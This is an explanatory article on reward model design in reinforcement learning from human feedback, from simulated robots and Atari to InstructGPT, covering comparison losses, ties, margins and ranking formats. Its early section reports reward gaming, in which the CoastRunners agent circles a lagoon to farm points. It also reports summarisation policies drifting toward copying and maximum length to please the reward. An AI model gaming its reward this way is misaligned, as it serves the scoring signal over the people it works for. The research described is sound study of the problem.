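# Reward model design from simulated control tasks to text generation

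## Learning a reward from human comparisons, in simulated control and in text

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. People compare examples of what the system did and pick the better one. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the system then trains to earn a high score from it. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind scaled the idea up to deep neural networks in 2017, using simulated robots and Atari video games. Between 2019 and 2022, OpenAI applied it to language models, ending with InstructGPT, whose methods the company reused for ChatGPT. Developers still rely on RLHF in 2026, as one stage of a longer process. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) lists it alongside supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates sample answers,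 and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

### Why learn a reward

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. At each time step, the agent receives an observation of its environment and picks an action. The environment changes in response and returns a number called the reward. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In modern systems it is usually a neural network, which training adjusts to increase the total reward over time.

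Lambert illustrates this with a thermostat. It observes the room temperature, switches a heater on or off, and receives a reward of 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first it switches at random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many episodes, it learns to heat when the room is cold and stop when it is warm, without being given that rule.

A designer can write the reward for a thermostat in one line. A game's score can serve as a ready-made reward, but maximizing it may not achieve the game's aim. In the boat race CoastRunners, the player is supposed to finish the course quickly but earns points by hitting targets along it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on those points. It found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed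 other boats and went the wrong way round the track, yet scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

Many tasks lack even a misleading score. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where the reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings and it is not clear how to write one. A person could demonstrate the task for the agent to imitate, but few people can demonstrate how to move a many-jointed robot with a body unlike their own. An agent that only imitates a person also cannot do much better than that person, as Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) point out in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. The remaining option is for a person to score everything the agent does, which would take far too much human time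 when training requires hundreds or thousands of hours of experience.

With a learned reward, people only need to judge a small sample of the behaviour, and the reward model scores the rest. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) reports that a person had to review about 0.1% of the agent's behaviour.

The best-known demonstration is a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the training used about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of one evaluator's time, while the policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward for the same trick by hand, which produced a less elegant backflip. The researchers judged the backflips themselves, so this demonstration is weak evidence about what an untrained person could teach, though the paper's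 main experiments used outside contractors.

Earlier researchers had tried learning from rankings on small problems, such as control tasks with four degrees of freedom, where they could assume that the reward was a weighted sum of hand-coded features. Christiano and colleagues present scale as their own contribution. They work with robots that have dozens of degrees of freedom and with games that the agent sees only as pixels.

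### The training loop

The loop has the same outline for a robot and a chatbot. First, the current policy produces behaviour. A robot moves or an agent plays a game, and software cuts short clips from the recording. In text generation, a language model writes two or more responses to the same prompt.

In the 2017 study, contractors compared pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and could answer left, right, tie or can't tell. They took three to five seconds per answer on average. They had a short description of the task and were told to choose the clip "in which better things happen", judging only what they saw in it. For text, labellers read the prompt as well as the responses. The 2017 researchers asked for comparisons instead of scores because people gave comparisons more consistently. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*,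 had the same problem with absolute scores in their early trials on text.

Next, the reward model trains on the stored answers. It gives each piece of behaviour a score, and training adjusts the model until the pieces people preferred tend to score higher. The difference between two scores is used to predict how likely a person is to prefer one piece to the other.

The policy then trains by ordinary reinforcement learning, using rewards from the reward model. This step needs no human time, however many attempts the policy makes. As the policy improves, its new behaviour is used for new comparisons and the loop repeats, because the policy reaches situations for which the reward model has seen no labels. The work on control and the work on text differed, among other things, in how often they went back to the labellers.

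### Many steps in an environment, one response to a prompt

The robot tasks run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The policy starts out random. At each time step, it chooses forces for the robot's joints, and the simulator computes how the body moves. A clip of a second and a half covers between 15 and 60 steps. The Atari agent sees the last four frames of the game and picks a joystick move. In both cases, an action limits what is possible later. For example, a robot that has tipped too far will fall whatever forces the policy chooses next. The reward model scores every time step, and a clip's score is the sum over its steps. Training therefore spreads the labeller's single verdict over the whole clip, and the policy receives a reward at each step.

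A language model does not act in a simulated world. The prompt comes from a dataset, and the policy, which can already write because of its pretraining, adds one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) counts each token as a time step, so formally its model also acts over many steps, but the only change between steps is the added token. When the response is complete, the reward model takes the prompt and response and returns one number. The episode then ends, and the next prompt does not depend on the last answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) calls this a bandit environment, a term that comes from slot machines, where each pull of the lever is a separate gamble. Many practitioners go further and treat the whole response as a single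 action.

In the text work, a 40-token summary receives a single reward, which doesn't indicate which tokens earned it. The control agents discount future rewards, multiplying them by 0.99 or 0.995 for each step of delay, whereas the text work sets this factor to 1 so that early and late tokens count equally. A random robot policy can hardly get worse with training, but a pretrained language model that writes fluent English can stop doing so if the reward model happens to score gibberish highly.

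The settings also differ in how well researchers can check the result. Every standard robot task and Atari game has a true reward, which the researchers could hide from the agent and use afterwards to evaluate it. Christiano and colleagues covered the on-screen score with a black patch and removed the signals that mark the end of a game, because both reveal information about the task. They could also replace the human with a program that always prefers the clip with more true reward, which made it easy to rerun an experiment with one component missing.

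Summaries have no built-in measure of quality like the reward in a simulated control task. As a partial substitute, Ziegler and colleagues used a classifier of product reviews to simulate a labeller who prefers positive text. They found that training on 20,000 to 60,000 of its choices produced a policy nearly as good as training directly on its scores. For real tasks they had to ask people again, and they warned that asking the same pool of labellers shows only that the model fits those labellers' judgements. The control experiments therefore usually give clearer evidence about a design choice, even where the text experiments are closer to present use.

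### Five papers, 2017 to 2022

Sizes in the table are in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. GPT-2 and GPT-3 are OpenAI's language models of 2019 and 2020.

| Paper | Task | Labels | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Eight simulated robot tasks, seven Atari games | 700 comparisons per robot task, 5,500 per game | Nearly matched training on the true reward for robots; substantial learning on most games |
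| Ibarz and colleagues, 2018 | Nine Atari games, with human demonstrations added | Up to 6,800 comparisons per game, mostly from a program | Beat pure imitation in seven games, superhuman in two |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Continuing a story in a given style; summarising (GPT-2, 774 million) | 5,000 for style, 60,000 for summaries | Labellers preferred the tuned model's continuations to the untuned model's 86% of the time |
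| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Summarising Reddit posts | 64,832 comparisons | Labellers preferred a 1.3-billion model to the reference summaries 61% of the time, against 43% for a supervised model ten times larger |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Following written instructions of many kinds | Rankings for 33,000 prompts | Labellers preferred InstructGPT at 1.3 billion to GPT-3 at 175 billion |

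The label counts are in different units. In 2017 a label was a choice between two clips, in 2019 it was a choice among four texts, and in 2022 labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. The cost per label also rose steeply. For an Atari game, Christiano and colleagues estimated about $36 of labour at the US minimum wage and $25 of computing. The 2020 summarisation data took thousands of labeller hours, and the reinforcement learning for the largest model took about 320 GPU-days.

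In the 2017 results, human labels were between half as efficient and just as efficient as the program's perfect labels, depending on the task. On the driving game Enduro, human labels led to better play than the true score did, because labellers rewarded any progress towards passing a car. On Q\*bert, the agent never got past the first level. Each result with human labels comes from a single run, so small gaps between the curves could be due to chance.

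Ibarz and colleagues added demonstrations because comparisons can only steer behaviour that the agent already produces. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two games that need long exploration, comparisons alone led to no progress. Their agent first imitated a human player, then improved by training on the learned reward. The summarisation and InstructGPT projects followed the same order, starting with a language model already trained on human-written examples.

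The first summarisation policy, which Ziegler and colleagues trained, copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones by a wide margin, and they liked a baseline that copied the first three sentences even more. The researchers had told the labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and concluded that the labellers were judging something other than the quality the researchers had in mind. The training method worked as designed, but it optimised the policy for the wrong judgements. For its next project, OpenAI trained its labellers closely and monitored them. These labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another.

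Summary length accounts for part of the 2020 gains. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that labellers tended to favour longer summaries and that the models converged on the longest length allowed. After correcting for length, the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries were still preferred to the reference summaries 65% of the time, down from 70%.

InstructGPT extended the task from summaries to whatever customers typed into OpenAI's interface. Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3, which is the same size, 85% of the time. Most of the test prompts came from people using earlier InstructGPT models, which probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but labellers also preferred InstructGPT on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3.

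No author is on all five papers, but each paper shares authors with the one before. Paul Christiano is on every paper except the 2018 one, and Dario Amodei is on the first four. Jan Leike worked on the two Atari papers at DeepMind and was one of the two team leads for InstructGPT at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving is on both the 2018 paper and the first language-model paper, and Jeff Wu is on all three language-model papers. Given this overlap, later projects may have reused a component because it had outperformed alternatives in a test, or simply because the same people had used it before.

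The following sections cover the parts of the loop, starting with the loss that turns comparisons into scores, the number of responses a labeller compares at once, the network that computes the reward, and the use of several such networks as an ensemble. They then cover when the labels are collected, the penalty that keeps a language model near its starting point, how the scores are normalised, and the algorithm that trains the policy.

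## The pairwise comparison loss

Labellers say which clip or response they prefer, but the policy needs numbers to train on. The projects from 2017 to 2022 all convert choices into numbers with the Bradley-Terry model or its extension to more than two options. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. It gives a probability for each possible choice. Training the reward model minimises a loss, which measures how badly those probabilities fit the choices people made.

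### From choices to scores

The Bradley-Terry model assigns every item a positive strength, p. The chance that a judge prefers item A to item B is A's share of their combined strength, p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). If the strengths are 3 and 1, A wins three times in four. A neural network can output any number, including a negative one, so Lambert and others write the strength as the exponential of a score r:

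P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r(A)) leaves only the difference between the scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, A has a probability of 0.5 of winning. The score difference is the log-odds of A winning, so a difference of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1, or a probability of 0.731, and a difference of 2 means odds of about 7.4 to 1, or a probability of 0.881. The probability depends only on the difference, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

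Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to the Elo ratings of chess players, where a difference in points also predicts who will win. One unit of reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points. Stiennon and colleagues interpret their reward model's scores in the same way. The human-written summaries they filtered out of their dataset scored more than 0.5 lower on average than those they kept, which means odds of about 1.6 to 1 in favor of the kept summaries.

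The loss for one comparison, called the cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the labeller's choice. Suppose the preferred response scores 1.2 and the other scores 0.2. The model then gives the preferred response a probability of 0.731, and the loss is 0.313. If the labeller had picked the other response, the loss would have been 1.313.

Training moves the two scores apart by an amount proportional to the probability that the reward model gave to the wrong outcome, here 0.269. A pair that the model ranks correctly with a gap of 6 has almost no effect, because that probability is only 0.0025. Most of the learning therefore comes from close pairs and pairs that the model ranks incorrectly.

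### A sum over the clip, one score for the response

In the 2017 version, the items are clips, and the score of a clip is the sum of the rewards at its time steps:

P(clip 1 over clip 2) = σ(sum of rewards in clip 1 − sum of rewards in clip 2)

If the rewards in the first clip add up to 5 and those in the second add up to 3, the model predicts a probability of 0.881 that a labeller will prefer the first.

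The loss depends only on each clip's total predicted reward. A 25-step Atari clip totals 5 whether the network gives 0.2 to every step or 5 to one step and 0 to the rest. A single comparison also raises the reward of every step in the preferred clip by the same amount, including steps in which nothing useful happened. Identifying the steps that mattered therefore takes many comparisons. Because the network must give the same frames the same reward wherever they appear, frames that are common in winning clips end up with higher rewards than frames that appear equally often in winning and losing clips.

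This works only if each moment contributes a fixed amount to the labeller's judgement, whatever else is in the clip. The sum also counts early and late moments equally, and Christiano and colleagues describe this as treating the labeller as indifferent to when things happen. The policy does discount later rewards, but at 0.99 per step this lowers their weight by only about a fifth over an Atari clip.

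Labellers could avoid the problem of dividing credit by comparing single moments. When Christiano and colleagues cut the clips to one frame in a test on the robot tasks, however, they found that they would have needed many more comparisons to get the same results. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per clip, but less per frame. People needed some time to understand even a very short clip, but for longer clips the time they took was roughly proportional to the clip's length. The researchers chose the shortest length at which this was true. Riad Akrour and colleagues had earlier asked people to compare whole trajectories. By using short clips, Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times the human time.

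For text, Stiennon and colleagues kept the formula but dropped the sum. Here r(x, y) is the score of the whole response y to the prompt x:

loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred response) − r(x, other response))

This version uses a network that scores the whole response, so it does not have to treat the score as a sum of independent contributions from each part. The network can learn that one false sentence can ruin an otherwise good summary, which such a sum cannot represent well.

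The single score is still the norm. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the standard method as applying a Bradley-Terry loss to the network's output at the final token. The network also produces an output at every earlier token, but these are discarded in both training and use.

### Wrong answers, ties and "can't tell"

Under the plain formula, the predicted chance that a labeller picks the clip with the lower reward shrinks towards zero as the gap grows. But a contractor who answers every few seconds with the arrow keys will sometimes press the wrong one, even when the right answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that labellers answer at random 10% of the time. Half of those random answers go to each clip, so the predicted probability becomes 0.9 × σ(gap) + 0.05. The table shows the effect.

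| Gap between clip sums | Probability, plain | Probability, 10% random | Loss on a wrong label, plain | Loss on a wrong label, 10% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.843 | 2.13 | 1.85 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.948 | 6.00 | 2.95 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.950 | 10.00 | 2.99 |

With the correction, the loss on a wrong label cannot exceed 3.0. The effect on training is larger than the table suggests. At a gap of 6, a mislabelled pair pulls the scores together about 23 times less strongly than under the plain loss, so one accidental mislabel does little damage to a ranking that many other comparisons support.

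There is little evidence that the correction helps. The researchers list it among several changes that helped in early experiments, but none of their published ablations (experiments that remove one component at a time) removes it. Even if one had, it could not have shown the correction's value with real people, because the ablations used labels from a program that never made mistakes.

None of the text papers kept the term. Ziegler and colleagues give a plain cross-entropy loss over four options, and Stiennon and colleagues give the plain pairwise loss above. The InstructGPT paper averages that pairwise loss over all pairs in a ranking.

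None of these papers explains the omission, but a rough calculation suggests that it mattered little. In the 2020 summarisation data, two labellers agreed 72% of the time. If every pair were equally hard, each labeller would have to pick the more popular summary about 83% of the time to produce that figure. This implies a gap of 1.6, at which the 10% assumption lowers the predicted probability by only about three points. Most disagreement about text seems to concern close calls, which the plain model already allows for. Stiennon and colleagues also tried removing labels given with low confidence, or labellers who often disagreed with the researchers, but the reward model did not improve.

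The treatment of ties changed as well. In 2017 a tie counted as half a vote for each clip. The loss on a tied pair is lowest, at 0.693, when the two sums are equal, and rises to 1.127 when they differ by 2, so ties pull the sums together. The researchers discarded "can't tell" answers, which carry no information about relative quality. In the instructions for the pendulum task, they told contractors to expect many ties, when the pendulum had fallen in both clips, and many "can't tell" answers, when it was off the screen. Ties were also common when a program labelled clips from games with sparse points, because often neither clip contained any. They were still informative as long as they did not dominate the data.

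In 2019 labellers could not declare a tie. The 2020 interface asked them to rate, on a nine-point scale, how confident they were that one summary was better. The loss, as printed, uses only which summary they preferred. The researchers used the confidence ratings when choosing between reward models. For each labeller, they found the confidence level above which the labeller should agree with them 80% of the time, and they evaluated the models using only comparisons above that level.

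Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) brought back half votes in *WebGPT*, which trained a version of GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web. Labellers could rate two answers as equally good, and the reward model trained on these ties as 50% labels. The paper describes no allowance for labellers responding at random.

### Comparisons or absolute scores

Christiano and colleagues found that comparisons worked much better than exact scores for training a reward model on the robot tasks, even though a choice between two items carries at most 1 bit of information and a rating out of ten can carry up to 3.3. A program provided both kinds of feedback, so human inconsistency could not affect the result. For the scores, the program gave the exact total reward of each clip, and the model learned to predict that total by minimising the squared error.

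The likely reason is that the rewards varied widely in size. If one clip has a true total of 50 and another 0.1, a 10% error on the first adds 25 to the squared error, while a 100% error on the second adds 0.01, so training concentrates on the large totals. A comparison depends only on which total is larger. On Atari, the researchers had clipped the rewards so that the model effectively had to predict only their sign, and neither method was consistently better. The robot result is strong evidence about that form of regression, since the scores contained no human error, but it does not show that comparisons would beat scores on a well-chosen scale.

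For text, Ziegler and colleagues first asked labellers to rate responses from 1 to 10, but gave this up because of how people used the ratings. Two good labellers would often put responses in roughly the same order but use different parts of the scale, so the researchers had to rescale each person's ratings. Many ratings clustered around values such as 7 and 8, and a careless worker could pass the quality checks by always answering in that range. Ratings also drifted during training, because labellers got used to better text as the policy improved. In tests with simulated labels, comparisons were almost as useful as scores. OpenAI's 2020 project trained on comparisons but still used seven-point ratings to evaluate finished summaries for accuracy, coverage and coherence.

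*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) gives a theoretical argument for combining the two. It proves that reducing the squared error of individual scores also lowers an upper bound on the error in predicted comparisons. For example, if every predicted score is within 0.1 of the truth, the model can misorder two responses only if their true scores differ by less than 0.2. But the proof assumes the true scores are available, and Ziegler's labellers had trouble supplying them.

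### What the loss assumes about people

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives conditions under which human choices follow the formula. Every response to a prompt has a fixed true value. Each labeller perceives that value with a personal error and picks the response that seems better. The difference between the errors on two responses follows a logistic distribution, a bell curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal curve. If the difference is normally distributed instead, the result is a model that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927.

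Under these conditions, all labellers share one scale and have the same spread of errors. In the 2020 data, agreement between labellers and researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labellers on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest, so the spread probably differed between labellers.

A single scale also hides the reason for a disagreement. If 60% of labellers firmly prefer short answers and 40% firmly prefer long ones, the best fit is a gap of 0.41. The fit would be the same if every labeller were unsure and leaned 60 to 40 towards short answers. Stiennon and colleagues give a real example, picked to illustrate a trade-off. A woman whose mother left when she was 14 writes that she is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress with her future mother-in-law. One summary covers most of her worries but wrongly says that she doubts whether to try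 on dresses. The other is accurate but mentions only her fear of crying and causing offence. Four labellers chose the first and three the second. The best fit is a gap of 0.29, which does not show that people were weighing coverage against accuracy.

The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that preferences are transitive, meaning that if people prefer A to B and B to C, they must prefer A to C. If A beats B with a probability of 0.731 and B beats C with the same probability, each score gap is 1, so the gap between A and C is 2 and A must beat C with a probability of 0.881. If instead A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time, the best the model can do is give all three the same score and predict 50% for every pair. Sun and colleagues credit this objection to Rémi Munos and colleagues, who also pointed out in 2023 that the response with the highest score need not be the one people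 would choose most often.

For clips, the model also assumes that people judge by summed reward, but the 2017 results contain evidence against this. In Enduro, a clip of the car closing in on a rival and a clip of it falling behind may both contain no points. The two clips then tie under the game's own reward, but labellers preferred the first. The learned reward therefore mixed what had happened with what labellers expected to happen next.

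Clips also start from different situations, because the researchers could not reset the simulator to an arbitrary state. A robot that starts upright and stumbles may collect more total reward than one that starts off balance and recovers as well as possible, though a labeller might reasonably prefer the second. W. Bradley Knox and colleagues have proposed modelling such judgements by regret, meaning how far the agent's choices fall short of the best ones available from where it started, instead of by total reward. In 2017, the researchers tried to discourage such judgements by telling Atari labellers to ignore how the agent had got into its situation and to treat a clip that starts after the agent's death as average play. This difficulty largely disappears in text, since both responses answer the same prompt.

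The amount of data is also a concern, because Bradley and Terry's method suits a small number of competitors who meet often. In Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two language models, Sun and colleagues count 130 models and 1.7 million comparisons, or more than 26,000 per model. In reward modelling, the competitors are individual responses, and each usually appears in one comparison, which is far too few to estimate a separate score for each response. The method still works because a network computes the scores from the text, so a comparison between two responses also changes the scores of similar ones. Sun and colleagues prove that, for a simple kind of network and a sufficiently smooth true reward, the learned differences between scores approach the true ones as the data grow. Their result works best for comparisons between responses of fairly similar quality,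 because when one response wins almost every time, a tiny error in the estimated probability causes a large error in the estimated difference.

### A classifier instead of a pairwise loss

Sun and colleagues also question whether a reward model needs to predict probabilities. If it is used only to pick the best of several responses, it needs only to rank them correctly. They call this order consistency. Any rescaling that keeps the order, such as cubing every score, would work equally well.

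This allows a simpler method, which splits each comparison into its two responses, labels the winner 1 and the loser 0, and trains an ordinary classifier to predict the label from a single response. The classifier's log-odds serve as the reward. In effect, the classifier estimates how likely a response is to beat a randomly chosen one. The classifier doesn't have to be a neural network, so the researchers also tried LightGBM, a widely used program that combines many small decision trees.

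The comparison covered over 12,000 runs with six language models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without supervised fine-tuning) and two sets of prompts, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. An existing reward model labelled the pairs, with added errors that were more frequent for close pairs. The rate of wrong labels ranged from 5% to 38%. For each test prompt, the trained reward model picked the response it scored highest out of 500, and the existing reward model's score for that response measured success.

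The classifiers generally did better than the Bradley-Terry model, and their lead grew as the labels got worse. They were also ahead at every amount of data, from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons. Bradley-Terry did better only when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Human labels on text are rarely that accurate, so the result matters in practice. However, all the methods used fixed numerical summaries of the text, whereas developers usually train the whole language model as the reward model. The labels also came from a model with a single consistent scale, so the experiment could not test how well either method works when people want different things.

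Picking the best of 500 responses depends only on the order of their scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on the distances between them. Suppose one policy produces responses scoring 0 and 2 equally often, and another always scores 1. Their average rewards are equal. If a rescaling turns 2 into 10 and leaves the other scores alone, the order stays the same, but the first policy's average reward becomes five times the second's. This problem is worse in control because rewards add up over time. Christiano and colleagues did not reduce robot rewards to their sign because the rewards' relative size mattered for learning. Order consistency is therefore a sufficient standard for choosing among finished responses, but a weaker one for training a policy.

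The same study argues for comparing responses to different prompts. Two responses to the same prompt from the same model are often about equally good, and labellers make more mistakes on close pairs. In the simulations, comparisons across prompts produced better reward models in nearly all settings, with the largest gains where responses to the same prompt were very similar. Pairing the best and worst of ten responses to each prompt instead removed most of this advantage. However, a simulated labeller can score any response, whereas a person would have to decide whether a good recipe is better than a fair legal explanation. That may bring back the inconsistency that led researchers to abandon absolute ratings.

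### Margins and distributions

The plain pairwise loss remains the usual starting point for new methods. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), for example, presents it as the common way to train a reward model. Much recent work tries to recover how much better one response is than the other, which the plain loss leaves out.

One approach subtracts a margin m from the gap between the two scores, so that the loss becomes −log σ(gap − m). For a gap of 1, adding a margin of 1 raises the loss from 0.313 to 0.693, and training pushes the scores further apart. A larger margin suits pairs with a clear winner. Labellers can record how clear the winner is, and a scale like the nine-point confidence scale of 2020 would provide suitable data, but this makes labelling more expensive.

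*ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) computes the margin from the reward model itself. The paper deals with chatbots that play fictional characters, for which good labels are hard to get. Its reward model can still generate text, and the margin is larger when the model assigns the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. If the rejected response is more probable, the margin is negative and the loss on that pair shrinks. Like the 2017 allowance for random answers, this makes doubtful labels count for less, but the adjustment differs from pair to pair.

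Fang and colleagues report a 13% improvement over a standard Bradley-Terry model in ranking responses. Their system also automatically labelled and rewrote more examples for training, so the margin may account for only part of the gain.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the single score with a probability for each rating from 1 to 9. The reward model is a language model that reads the response, and the rating probabilities come from those it assigns to the digits as its next token. The loss uses the chance that a rating drawn for the preferred response is higher than one drawn for the other. For example, if the preferred response has a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 5, and the other is equally likely to get a 6 or a 4, that chance is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The spread of the distribution can express uncertainty, and two separate peaks can represent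 labellers who disagree. For reinforcement learning, the method reduces the distribution to its average.

This study directly compares the losses, using the same 7-billion-parameter language model and role-playing data for each. The overall scores average four measures of how well each reward model ranks responses.

| Training method | Role-play data only | With general data added |
|---|---|---|
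| Plain Bradley-Terry | 63.5 | 66.3 |
| Bradley-Terry with a margin | 64.2 | 67.9 |
| Distribution over ratings | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| Distribution plus quality labels | 65.4 | 70.2 |

The distribution beats the plain loss by 0.8 to 1.8 points, but it beats the version with a margin by only 0.1 to 0.2, so a simple margin achieves most of this modest gain. In a separate test on a 32-billion-parameter model, going back to the plain loss lowered performance by between 1.1% and 2.1%.

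The last row of the table adds absolute judgements. Annotators marked each response as good, normal or bad, and training pushed the response's ratings into the matching third of the scale. On role-playing data, which people labelled carefully, this helped in both settings. On general data, where an AI system did most of the labelling and people made only simple corrections, accuracy rose on one family of benchmarks and fell on most of the others. The researchers attributed this to noise in the quality labels.

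## Choosing among several responses instead of two clips

Labellers could judge two clips within seconds, but text takes longer because they have to read the prompt before judging any response. Once they have read it, judging more responses takes little extra time, so some text projects used larger comparisons. Labellers chose the best of four responses in 2019, compared pairs in 2020, and ranked four to nine responses in 2022. The larger formats collect more information per prompt, but the training examples are less independent, and some ways of using them rely on stronger assumptions about how people choose.

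### Sharing the cost of the prompt

Ziegler and colleagues offered labellers four options to spread the effort of reading and understanding the prompt over more responses. In their summarisation tasks, a post could be 500 tokens long and a summary 75. Judging two summaries of a full-length post means reading about 650 tokens, and judging four means reading 800, which is only 23% more. The benefit was smaller in the style tasks, where going from two options to four increased the reading by about half, because the prompt was only 32 to 64 tokens long and each continuation about 24.

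Comparing more responses at once can also give more information, measured in bits. One bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. Choosing the best of four responses gives at most 2 bits. Ranking all four gives at most 4.6 bits, because there are 24 possible orders, and ranking nine gives at most 18.5 bits, because there are 362,880. The table applies these limits to a 500-token post with 75-token summaries.

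| Labeller's answer | Tokens to read | Most it can convey | Tokens read per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better of two | 650 | 1 bit | 650 |
| Best of four | 800 | 2 bits | 400 |
| Ranking of four | 800 | 4.6 bits | 174 |
| Ranking of nine | 1,175 | 18.5 bits | 64 |

Clips have no shared prompt, so choosing the best of four would have been no more efficient than comparing two separate pairs. Either way, the labeller would have watched four clips and conveyed 2 bits.

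Real answers convey much less information than these limits allow, because people are inconsistent. If a labeller picks the more popular of two summaries 83% of the time, as agreement in the 2020 data roughly implies, the answer carries only about 0.34 bits about which one that is. Ranking also takes effort beyond reading the responses. A labeller who sorts nine responses by comparing two at a time may need 19 comparisons or more.

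### Best of four, then pairs, then rankings

In the 2019 project, the reward model scored all four responses, and a function called the softmax turned the scores into probabilities:

P(labeller picks response b) = exp(r(b)) / (exp(r(1)) + exp(r(2)) + exp(r(3)) + exp(r(4)))

With two responses, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. As with pairs, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the labeller's choice. The paper's equation omits the minus sign, so its "loss" is the average log-likelihood, which training should increase.

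Suppose the four responses score 2, 1, 0 and −1. The model gives them probabilities of 0.644, 0.237, 0.087 and 0.032. If the labeller picks the first, the loss is 0.440. Training raises the first response's score and lowers the other three in proportion to their probabilities, so the second response's score falls most. The labeller's choice contains no information about the order of the other three. If the second and fourth responses swapped scores, the loss would still be 0.440.

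Stiennon and colleagues went back to pairs and the two-item loss without explaining why. Pairs suited their project because labellers wrote down what they understood from each summary before seeing the original post, so every additional summary meant more work. Their nine-point confidence scale also has no simple equivalent for four summaries. The 2019 experience may also have influenced the choice, since Ziegler and colleagues reported that labellers often faced four summaries that each had some defect, and that even the researchers found it hard to weigh the defects consistently.

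For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues returned to comparing more than two responses at a time to speed up data collection. Half of the prompts used to train the reward model were no longer than 64 tokens, so reading each prompt once for several responses was probably not what saved the most time. Ranking also uses each response in several comparisons. Labellers first rated each response from 1 to 7 and answered questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. They then ranked all the responses, and the interface encouraged ties between those of similar quality.

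The researchers split each ranking into every possible pair and averaged the two-item loss over those pairs, rather than fitting a probability to the whole ranking. Four responses make six pairs and nine make 36, so the 33,207 training prompts would give between about 199,000 and 1.2 million pairs if there were no ties. The loss as printed does not cover ties, because it requires a preferred response in every pair.

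If the labeller ranks the same four responses in the order of their scores, the three neighbouring pairs each have a gap of 1 and a loss of 0.313. Two pairs have a gap of 2 and a loss of 0.127, and the top and bottom responses have a gap of 3 and a loss of 0.049. The mean loss over the six pairs is 0.207. This is lower than the best-of-four loss of 0.440 because two-way choices are easier to predict than four-way ones, so it doesn't mean the reward model is better. If the labeller had swapped the top two responses, the mean pairwise loss would have been 0.374 and the best-of-four loss 1.440.

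### Why shuffled pairs caused overfitting

The 36 pairs from a ranking of nine responses are not independent, because they come from one person's judgement of one prompt and each response appears in eight of them. Many of the results also follow from others, since a ranking is transitive. Thirty-six independent two-way answers could convey 36 bits, nearly twice as much as a ranking of nine.

When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs from all prompts into a single dataset, the reward model overfitted within one pass, fitting its training examples at the expense of accuracy on new ones. These models tend to overfit when they are trained on the same data twice, and shuffling causes similar repetition within one pass because each response from a ranking of nine comes up in eight separate updates. A network with 6 billion parameters can probably learn that a particular text wins, then predict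 its remaining pairs correctly without learning what made it good.

The solution was to treat all the pairs from one prompt as a single element of a training batch. The reward model scores each response once, those scores determine the loss for every pair, and all the pairs contribute to the same update. The model's parameters don't change between pairs, so what it learns from one pair can't help it memorise the answer to another. A batch held 64 prompts, so it could contain up to 64 × 36 = 2,304 comparisons.

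This also saves computation. Nine responses need nine passes through the network, whereas handling their 36 pairs separately takes at least 36. The researchers report much better accuracy and loss on held-out data, but they give no before-and-after figures.

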